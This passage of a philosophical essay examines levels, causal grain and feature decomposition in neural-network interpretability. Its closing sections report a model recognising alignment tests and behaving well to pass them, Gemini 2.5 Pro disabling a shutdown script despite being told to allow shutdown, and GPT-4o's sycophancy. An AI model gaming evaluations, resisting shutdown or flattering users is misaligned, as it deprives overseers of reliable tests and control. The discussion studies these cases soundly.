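Simplicity might narrow the options further. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the explanation with the shortest description among those that are accurate enough about each part they explain. They concede that the length of a description depends on who is interpreting it and what that person already knows. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. (Proportionality, the idea that a cause should be about as specific as its effect requires, is another possible guide.)

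We may even prefer an abstraction that doesn't fit perfectly. Suppose a network answers the equality task correctly except for one pair of shapes, which it treats as the same when they differ. Strictly speaking, it implements an algorithm with that exception built in, and under that description it never makes a mistake. We can say that it misrepresents the pair only if we describe it as imperfectly following the simpler algorithm, which has no exception.

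*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) avoids some of these choices by testing whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter to the task. If one network's variants resemble the other network about as much as they resemble the original, the two networks probably work in the same way. On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, against 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits, though models in one family may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task. But Sun and Toneva still measure resemblance by linear maps, and they define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because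 without that condition absurd results follow about which algorithms are equivalent.

These restrictions can rule out the artificial maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, but they don't always single out one model. The S-model and the T-model both fit the adding network under rotations, for every possible input, and they are equally simple. A realist about the network's levels would have to say either that both are real, though neither is above, below or at the same level as the other, or that some further fact favors one of them. The effect of more training might be such a fact, if training could change what the network does with $x + y$ more easily than what it does with $y + z$. But there is no reason to expect this of a network that only adds three copied numbers.

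## Can scale or causal grain replace levels in describing a network?

Eronen, like Potochnik and McGill, proposes replacing levels with scale. Eronen requires only a measurable quantity, and a network has many. But quasi-levels also require different causes to dominate in different ranges of the quantity. The candidates below extend that idea to networks.

### Scales in a network

Physical size is the scale biologists use most, and it has no useful counterpart in a neural network. An attention head computes the same thing whether its weights are stored on one chip or several. Size matters in biology because it limits what a thing can do, such as how much one squirrel can affect the evolution of oaks. In a transformer, a single neuron writes to the same residual stream that every later part reads, so being small doesn't confine it to small effects.

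The obvious substitute for levels is the number of parameters. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has about 4.7 million weights and a layer has about 7.1 million, while heads and neurons are much smaller. The parts cluster at a few sizes only because engineers chose those sizes and repeated them. The 26 heads in the circuit for identifying indirect objects have about 5.1 million weights in total, close to the number in one MLP block, but researchers studying either would learn nothing from the similarity.

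It isn't even clear how to measure the size of the parts that training creates. A subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix, of the kind that Bushnaq and colleagues look for, contributes to all 589,824 numbers in the matrix, but 1,536 numbers are enough to specify it. Counting dimensions doesn't help much, because researchers usually treat a feature as a single direction, which makes nearly all features the same size.

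We learn at least something about a process from the number of layers it spans. For instance, the circuit that continues repeated sequences spans two layers. But distance in layers hardly limits influence, since a head in the last layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote.

Distance in tokens is a more promising scale, because the structure of language varies with it. Spelling depends on a token's immediate neighbors, grammar mostly on the same sentence, and topic on the whole document. So we might expect different processes to dominate over 2, 20 and 500 tokens, much as competition and climate affect where birds live over different distances. But the attention heads that continue repeated sequences can work at many distances, because they attend to matches in the earlier text rather than to a token a fixed number of places back.

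Researchers could help settle this by hiding all text beyond a certain distance, varying that distance, and recording which heads the model depends on most at each distance. Sharp changes at particular distances would mark quasi-levels, though only for the question of how the model predicts text.

Scale in Potochnik and McGill's sense, the extent of a set of observations, also matters in practice because it limits which features researchers can find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for features in GPT-2 small using texts of at most 128 tokens, although the model can read 1,024. With texts that short, researchers can't find a feature that depends on something 500 tokens back, just as ecologists couldn't see the effects of climate in plots of a few square meters.

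The cleanest division is by time scale. Activations change while a model processes a text, whereas weights change only during training, over many thousands of steps. Different causes dominate at these two time scales, which makes them good quasi-levels, but they separate processes rather than parts. Researchers can also find when an ability appears in training, but they can't learn from this where its parts belong in the finished mechanism.

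Even a good scale would miss some differences, because it puts everything in a single line, whereas explanations often form only a partial order, as Robertson and Wilson (2024) point out in *Levels of Explanation*. In the network that adds three numbers, for instance, $x + y$ and $y + z$ each cover two hidden units in one layer at one moment, so they can't be distinguished by size, depth or time.

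### Proportional causes

*Causal grain* is how finely or coarsely a causal description divides its variables. The idea comes from philosophers of causation and explanation, who wanted to know why a less detailed account of a cause can be better. It is not one of the replacements for levels that the skeptics themselves proposed.

In 1992 Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning roughly that it should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference. James Woodward later put the idea in terms of interventions, so that a good description of a cause specifies which changes to it would change the effect.

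Suppose a unit triggers an output whenever its activation exceeds 4, and its activation on some input is 7.3. "Because the activation was 7.3" is a true explanation of the output, but it wrongly suggests that 7.2 might not have been enough. "Because it was above 4" is a better explanation. "Because it was above 0" is too coarse, since it includes an activation of 2, at which the unit triggers nothing.

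Robertson and Wilson object that anyone can produce a coarse description by dropping decimal places. Proportionality partly answers this objection. The unit's behavior changes at 4, so a description that marks that boundary is informative about the unit in a way that rounding 7.3 to 7 is not.

However, the right grain under proportionality depends on the effect being explained, so proportionality doesn't give a network one correct grain. Neurons in GPT-2 small have no sharp threshold, so explaining exactly what a neuron adds to the residual stream requires its exact activation. If we want to explain why the model answered "Paris" and not "Rome" on the same input, many other activations of that neuron might have led to the same answer, so it is better to give the range.

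### Choosing the variables

The philosopher L. R. Franklin-Hall has argued that Woodward's approach has a "variables problem", because rules like proportionality don't by themselves determine which variables to use. Suppose somebody describes the threshold unit with a variable that has only two values, 7.3 and 2.1. Every change in this variable changes the output, so "it was 7.3 and not 2.1" seems as proportional as "it was above 4". We could exclude this variable by requiring variables to cover every activation the unit could have. That seems sensible, but it is an extra rule about variables, and it doesn't explain why we should describe this unit at all.

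Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes a related objection to theories of mechanisms. Textbooks explain how a nerve cell passes on a signal by describing receptors, ion channels and the movement of ions. But we could also divide the cell into quarters along its length and say that the signal changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the state of the next, and so on to the far end. This account correctly describes real causes, but it explains very little.

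The quarter-neurons also pass the tests that philosophers of mechanism have offered for good parts. One possible test is whether a part's relevant properties are as stable as the behavior we want to explain. A quarter-neuron passes because it keeps relaying the signal in whatever conditions the whole cell does. It also passes Craver's test of mutual manipulability, since interfering with a quarter changes what the cell does, and stimulating the cell changes what the quarter does.

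We can construct a counterpart to the quarter-neuron in GPT-2 small by dividing its 12 layers into four groups of three. Each group has two possible states, according to whether its output will lead the rest of the model to "Paris" or to something else. This description is accurate, and its variables are perfectly proportional to the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the capital of France.

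Franklin-Hall treats describing a system at the wrong grain as one way of dividing it into the wrong parts. If that is right, researchers can't choose a grain first and decide on the parts later. Using the parts scientists already recognize isn't enough either, since she thinks this only reports what scientists do. Interpretability researchers should be especially wary of relying on familiar parts, because they have studied attention heads for years, and Bushnaq and colleagues' results suggest that heads may be the wrong units.

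### Effective information

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, has proposed a measure that could choose the grain for us. *Effective information* is roughly how much we learn about a system's next state from knowing which state an experimenter put it in. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) defines it as the mutual information between interventions and their effects when the experimenter sets the system to maximum entropy, which means using every state equally often. If $X$ is the state the experimenter chooses and $Y$ is the state that follows, then

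$$EI = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty measured in bits. When a coarse description scores higher than a fine one, Hoel calls this *causal emergence*.

Take a system with four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three (possibly the same one), and from the fourth it never moves. If the experimenter uses all four states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. Once we know the starting state, we are uncertain about the next one only in the three-quarters of cases that start in the first three states. The fine description therefore scores

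$$2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits.}$$

Grouping the first three states together and leaving the fourth on its own gives two states, each of which always leads to itself. This coarse description scores $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. It scores higher than the four-state description because it leaves out the random movement among the first three states.

*Emergence* (2025) explains that researchers using Hoel's measure must either choose a grouping of states beforehand or search for the one with the highest score. The search seems to be just what Franklin-Hall was asking for. It works in this small case, where only one of the 15 ways to group four states reaches 1 bit.

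The problem lies in the equal weights. The fine description uses the fourth state in a quarter of the interventions, but the coarse description uses it in half of them. We are therefore comparing two sets of experiments as well as two descriptions. If both descriptions use the same experiments, the difference disappears:

| How often the experimenter uses each of the four states | Fine description | Coarse description |
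|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This is an instance of a general theorem that grouping states never increases mutual information if the interventions stay the same. The score also depends on how many states we count. Suppose we split the fourth state into two, and the system moves between them at random. The split changes nothing else about the system, but it raises the fine description's score from 0.81 to 0.97.

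Hoel replies in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) that some systems have a causal capacity that only a coarse description fully uses. The four-state system yields at most 1 bit under any choice of weights. The coarse description reaches this maximum with equal weights, while the fine one needs unequal weights. This advantage is real, but it seems to be one of convenience, because the system has the same capacity however we describe it.

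Equal weights are even harder to justify for a network, because the result depends on the range of activations we choose. For the unit with a threshold of 4, spreading the interventions evenly over activations from 0 to 8 gives 1 bit, but using the range from 0 to 40 gives only 0.47. Weighting activations by how often ordinary text produces them would avoid this choice, and *When the map is better than the territory* considers natural inputs of this kind. But both descriptions would then have the same weights, so the coarse one couldn't score higher.

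*When the map is better than the territory* acknowledges that a coarse description can't score higher than the fine one on Hoel's measure if every fine state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. Sutter and colleagues' theorem assumed that no layer of a network loses information about the input. If that is true, a layer's states meet this condition, at least for real inputs, and by Hoel's measure we should never simplify a layer. *When the map is better than the territory* replies that the theory can still help when the finest scale is unknown, noisy or difficult to model. Researchers can read every number in a network, so only the difficulty of modeling applies there.

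The basic idea of causal emergence doesn't depend on effective information alone. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen other measures, from fields including statistics, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. Hoel (2025) revises the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, where he counts the reliance on effective information as a weakness of the original and argues that it underestimates causal emergence. But the fact that coarse descriptions sometimes score higher doesn't determine which interventions to use when we compare two descriptions of a language model.

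### Features that split

Interpretability researchers choose a grain whenever they set the size of a sparse autoencoder's *dictionary*, its list of features. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as occurring when the narrow features together cover about the same cases as the broad one and barely overlap with one another.

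Sometimes the broad feature remains but misses some cases. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not respond to "short" because a feature for that word responds instead. Researchers call this *absorption*. *Tree SAE* (2026) repeats the usual view that larger dictionaries make splitting worse.

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size yields *canonical* units, which they define as a unique and complete set of features that don't break down further. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model.

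To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some additions improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the network's activations, so they must have supplied something it lacked. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already contained something similar, which then counted twice. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in a smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries therefore find new features as well as splitting old ones.

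Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, to test whether features could be broken down. It rewrote 49,152 features as combinations of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. The feature for Albert Einstein became a combination of features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. For each of a sample of 1,000 features, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the simpler features that made it up and asked it to pick the original from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

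The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists could be in the part it missed. So the test doesn't show that the Einstein feature is only a combination of simpler ones, though it makes it hard to regard the features of a large dictionary as indivisible.

Leask and colleagues argue that the pressure on autoencoders to use few features at once leads larger dictionaries to combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to represent a blue square, but a dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination and use only one. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task, but acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very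 large dictionaries.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that, under this pressure, an optimal dictionary of unlimited size can have a separate feature for every data point. A common penalty adds up the strengths of all the active features. Suppose an activation vector extends 3 units along one feature's direction and 4 units along another at right angles to it. Using both features gives a penalty of 7, but using a single feature that points in the vector's direction gives a penalty of only 5.

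Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain a feature that is active only when another feature is, as a feature for labradors would be active only when one for dogs is. Splitting and absorption avoid this by making the features mutually exclusive. Dictionaries of this kind would therefore split "dog" into breeds even if the network represented both the breeds and dogs in general, so splitting isn't evidence about the network's own grain.

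### A case for fixed units

The best evidence that a fixed set of features exists comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a model builds its representations from a fixed stock of "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small dictionary will recover the most common of these features, and larger dictionaries will keep those and add rarer ones.

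Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries from different sets of texts shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older way of finding important directions in data, the overlap was at most 15%.

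Peng and colleagues also found features that disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for the initial letter "a" responded to 96% of the examples starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, the closest match responded to only 24%, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over. With 131,072 features, the figure was back to 95%, although the "ab" feature was still there. The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on that number seems to have caused most of the splitting.

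This is more consistent with Dorrell's proof than it may seem. The penalty Dorrell studied increases with the strength of every active feature, whereas Peng and colleagues fixed the *number* of active features, so a dictionary with spare capacity could use "a" alongside "ab" without adding to the penalty. Whether features split depends on these settings, which the researcher chooses.

Peng and colleagues' results weaken the argument that features simply get finer as dictionaries grow, but they don't overturn Leask and colleagues' findings about language models. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings, which are a model's final output, so no later part of the model uses the features in them. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream, which later layers do use, and which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next test. In addition, around 30% of the features in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries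 of size 4,096 failed to persist. Because they compared the features without intervening on them, the features' stability doesn't show that they have a causal role.

### What would it mean for two features to have the same grain?

Even if Peng and colleagues are right about atoms, those atoms would not all have the same grain. Their largest dictionary for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs in which one feature was a broader version of the other. One sequence ran from food to potatoes to hash browns. All three features could be equally basic to the model, so being a canonical unit is different from belonging to a particular level of detail.

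It is also difficult to say whether a feature represents a single concept without first choosing a grain. Zhang and Wang (2026) say in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that we can judge this only against a set of concepts at a stated granularity. For example, a feature for potatoes covers one item on a list of vegetables but several on a list of potato dishes.

We could define a feature's grain by how often it is active. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens, for example, would then have the same grain. This scale meets Eronen's standard, but it depends heavily on the choice of texts. One feature that Dorrell examined responds to islands and beaches in ordinary web text and to nested indentation in computer code, so its frequency could be quite different in web text and in code.

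Counting a variable's values would also give a definite answer, but not a very useful one. In the four-state system, "is it in state 4?" and "is it in state 1?" both have two possible answers. We can tell from the first answer whether the system will be in state 4 next, but we can't tell from the second whether it will be in state 1 next.

Causal grain avoids Eronen's dilemma about parts and wholes, and we can rank two descriptions by grain whenever one divides the same states more finely than the other. But identifying a single right grain for a whole network requires comparing features that don't divide up the same states. That comparison needs a rule for when two features have the same grain, which raises the same problem as deciding when two things are at the same level.

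Robertson and Wilson base their account of explanation on the relation of being at the same level, and leave open what this relation consists in. They note that explanations at the same level tend to compete. Lightning and a discarded match are competing explanations of a bushfire, but neither competes with climate change. Similarly, "the activation was 7.3" competes with "the activation was 5.1" but not with "the activation was above 4". On this approach, two answers have the same grain if they are alternative values of one variable. This rule is clear, but it is just as local as Craver's levels, and we can't use it to determine whether a feature for French has the same grain as a feature for potatoes.

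## Is a lower-level explanation of a network more fundamental than a higher-level one?

In one sense, a lower-level explanation is clearly more fundamental, because a network's weights and input determine its output. Two copies with the same weights can't score the next token differently given the same input. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this explains little. They compare researchers to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Researchers can read every weight exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, but they still don't know how most networks do what they do.

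Researchers have to decide what to study first, and which explanation to believe when two conflict. They usually argue about this in terms of levels. Some want to start with neurons, features and circuits and work up, while others want to start with behavior, or with patterns across the whole network, and work down.

In this dispute, "top-down" and "bottom-up" mostly refer to the size of what researchers study, but the words have other meanings too. Sun and Toneva call a method top-down if researchers begin by listing algorithms the network might use, and bottom-up if they begin with data. By that definition, someone who guesses an algorithm for a single attention head is working top-down.

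### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue for studying neural networks from the top down. They regard today's models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely study such systems by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's actions by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress those patterns.

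In terms of scale, the claim is that large patterns in a network are more regular than its small parts, so researchers will learn more from the patterns. This is close to Wimsatt's idea that regularities peak at certain sizes, and it doesn't assume levels of organization. But it needs evidence about networks, which the analogy with weather can't provide. A meteorologist can average over air molecules because molecules of one kind are interchangeable, but the weights of a trained network aren't, and averaging them would destroy the model. Brains are a better comparison, but the evidence from them doesn't favor either side. Psychologists can explain a lot without mentioning neurons, while the explanation of how mice learn a maze depended on a single type of receptor.

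Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite several studies in which circuits kept roughly the same algorithm throughout training and across models of different sizes, even when the components carrying it out changed. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different features that occupy much the same subspaces. So the higher-level pattern is sometimes more stable than its components. But researchers had to identify the components before they could tell that the algorithm had outlasted them.

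Hu and colleagues draw a more cautious lesson than Hendrycks and Hiscott do. They want researchers to treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to one thing should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information without that neuron, as happens in the prefrontal cortex. When they find a pattern across many neurons, they should check whether a few of them are enough to explain the behavior.

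Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that single components offer far less insight than the organization between them. The inference is weak, because removing a component that contributes to a behavior may change little if the component has a backup. GPT-2 small hardly got worse at naming the right person without its Name Mover heads, since other heads took over.

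Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice. One area of the cortex, which has a half in each hemisphere, maintains the plan for a movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover by the end of the delay. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and restore the other. The experimenters discovered this organization by interfering with the parts.

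### Brief explanations of enormous models

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation were enough, they suggest, nobody would have needed so large a model. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

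This argument is that no description of a large model can be both brief and complete. That is probably true, but it applies to large patterns at least as much as to small parts, so it isn't an argument about levels. A direction for honesty is a much shorter description than a circuit, so it presumably leaves out more of the rare cases.

Parts of a network can still be simpler than they look. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) discusses a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but Chris Olah and colleagues described its algorithm in a few sentences. Edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into detectors for full curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this description, and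 it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers needn't explain a model all the way down to its parameters, and that fairly abstract descriptions often suffice.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the argument that networks are too complex to understand. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than organisms, which biologists haven't given up on. This is a good reason to keep trying, though we can't conclude from it whether to start with small parts.

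### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott's remaining argument is that the detailed approach hasn't worked. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A neuron in another language model, BERT, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. (Saliency maps are an odd example, since they describe inputs and not small parts of a network.)

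Without levels, this becomes an argument about practical difficulty. Finding the small parts behind a behavior has taken a lot of work, and the results have seldom held up. The argument still works in that form, but better methods could overturn it.

Some researchers who used to study circuits now agree about how much effort that takes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. They advise researchers to pick a task that would show real progress and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. They had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly didn't. They still find the features useful for discovering things that nobody thought to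 look for. On this view, the right size of thing to study depends on the task, not on any general fact about networks.

Potts is more hopeful but concedes that he cannot point to a success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part in finding or fixing the problem.

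### Looking inside and looking at small parts

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who helped develop the weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal that Nanda and colleagues gave up. Gao compares studying a model's behavior to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed message reveals very little, whereas a debugger can reveal several of the programmer's wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this difference matters most when behavior can't distinguish between two hypotheses, for example when a model may be *scheming* (behaving well to hide other aims).

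Put in terms of grain, Gao's point is that a fine description can distinguish networks that a coarse one treats as the same. That still holds, almost by definition of a finer description. But it is a better reason to look inside a network than to look at its small parts. Representation engineers also look inside, and a hidden aim might be easier to see in a pattern across thousands of neurons than in any one of them. The label "top-down" obscures this because it groups steering a representation with reading a model's answers.

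Gao's other argument is that knowing why a safety method works gives researchers a better idea of when it will stop working in future models. This too can be stated as a claim about causes, without assuming levels. But it doesn't favor the finest details, because if future models use the same algorithms with different attention heads, the details of the current heads are the knowledge least likely to still apply.

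Gao argues that the track record shows progress. The circuit for identifying indirect objects has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. Circuits in weight-sparse models explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that these were new models trained to be interpretable, and that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

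A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even for one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and backup heads make this hard in practice. Any account of a network that leaves something out has this problem, whatever the size of the things it describes.

### Kästner and Crook's nested picture

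Kästner and Crook also want to look inside models, because nobody can test a model on every input it might receive. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers hadn't predicted this from ordinary testing, and highlighting the label as the important part of the image doesn't explain it. They then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand.

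Kästner and Crook call these "high-level neurons". A neuron is the smallest part that researchers usually study, so "high-level" must refer to what it represents or how late in the network it comes. The discovery is bottom-up if we go by the size of the part and top-down if we go by how abstract its content is. The argument is that researchers can anticipate some failures if they know a network's components and how these work together, and it doesn't depend on either description.

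Kästner and Crook say that the best explanations are "multi-level", and they include a diagram, based on Craver's work, of components that contain smaller components. In 2018, however, Kästner had argued that levels of mechanisms can't combine observations from different fields.

The two papers are more compatible than this suggests. The diagram shows only nesting, and doesn't require components in different branches to share a level. To combine evidence, Kästner and Crook rely on coordinating many instruments, citing her 2018 work. They also say that which elements of a system are relevant depends on someone's epistemic goals, much as her perspectives do. Their hope of explaining how a system works "as a whole" fits less well. Their diagram has a single overall behavior at the top, but a language model does many things, and the components for one needn't nest the same way as those for another.

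### Is there one true decomposition?

Some interpretability researchers hope to find a network's real parts, and write of "ground truth" features or of carving networks at their joints. Williams and colleagues think this assumes too much. Feature splitting, for instance, is a failure only if there was one correct list of features to find. They argue that mechanisms contain further mechanisms, none more real than the others. In their view, the best one to study depends on whether researchers want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. They also use this argument to dismiss Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is "reductionist".

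They rely on Craver's levels of mechanisms for this, which Eronen and Potochnik reject, but their reply about reductionism holds up without the levels because it requires only composition. A component can have components of its own, and an explanation can stop at any of them, so a mechanistic account needn't describe the smallest parts.

The argument against a single decomposition is weaker, because nested parts can all belong to one decomposition. It needs a premise about divisions that cut across each other, and work on networks provides examples of these. The S-model and the T-model divide the adding network in conflicting ways, and Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents cut across attention heads. Williams and colleagues would therefore have a stronger argument if they appealed to such divisions instead of levels.

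Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to take the opposite view. They think a trained network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. They consider other explanations faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, not just its output. But they say the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts and purposes, including how much precision they need. So they agree with Williams and colleagues that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, but disagree about whether all useful summaries describe one ideal account.

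Their test of faithfulness may not single out one explanation. Applied literally to the adding network, it favors an account that has the same three hidden values as the network and so doesn't summarize anything. If we allow a map to translate between activations and the steps of the explanation, the S-model and the T-model both pass.

### From small parts to large ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that researchers who have explained a network's details may find it hard, and perhaps impossible, to derive a higher-level account from them. They compare this to physics, where they say it isn't generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from the laws of particles. In a footnote they explain that they call features low-level in comparison with the circuits they make up, regardless of how abstract a feature's content is.

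That is composition, and the warning is weaker when restated in those terms. We can learn what a circuit does by running it, though we need to know how its features are connected as well as what they are. The warning is more serious if it is about maps between models. A researcher can know every activation without knowing which simple algorithm, if any, abstracts the network. Finding the map may take years, but that is a practical difficulty. Once researchers have an exact map, they can work out the effects of interventions on the algorithm from the network and the map.

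A detailed account of a network can also be insufficient because it leaves out something outside the network, such as the task that determines whether "Sydney" counts as a mistake. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people mostly use AI *systems*, where software around the model may give it tools, run it many times or connect it to other models. No amount of detail about the model covers what this software does. But this is a limit of the explanation's scope, so an account of the whole network's representations has it too.

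### A test that the model recognized

Potochnik and McGill argued that theories about smaller things don't automatically deserve more trust. Anthropic's 2025 testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda and colleagues describe, seems to count against their view. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%, although this only partly solved the problem.

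So evidence from inside the model corrected a conclusion about its behavior, but not because the evidence concerned something small. The direction was a single pattern across many neurons, so it described the model's internals coarsely. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would find better and cleaner directions, did not outperform it. The 8% is also a measurement of behavior. Changing the model's internals had made the same tests more informative.

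The 0% result lost credibility because there was specific evidence that the model recognized the tests. The 8% result also needs evidence, because subtracting a direction may push activations outside their normal range, and some of the bad behavior could be a side effect of that. Researchers could check this by subtracting unrelated directions of the same length. If those raised the rate of bad behavior just as much, the internal evidence would be no better than the original score. Potochnik and McGill's claim still holds in this case, since we have to compare the evidence for the two results and can't rank them by the size of what they describe.

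There is still a general reason to want internal evidence about models that can recognize tests, because that ability weakens all behavioral tests, while internal methods at least tend to fail in different ways. Another commenter on Gao's post points out that internal methods are vulnerable too, since using internal signals to improve models creates an incentive for the models to obscure what the signals measure.

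Sometimes the higher-level explanation settles the question. Nanda and colleagues studied a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and had been told that it would shut down if it asked for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, it always complied. Finding a circuit for disabling the script would have given more detail, but it wouldn't have shown on its own that the instructions conflicted, because the conflict was in the prompt.
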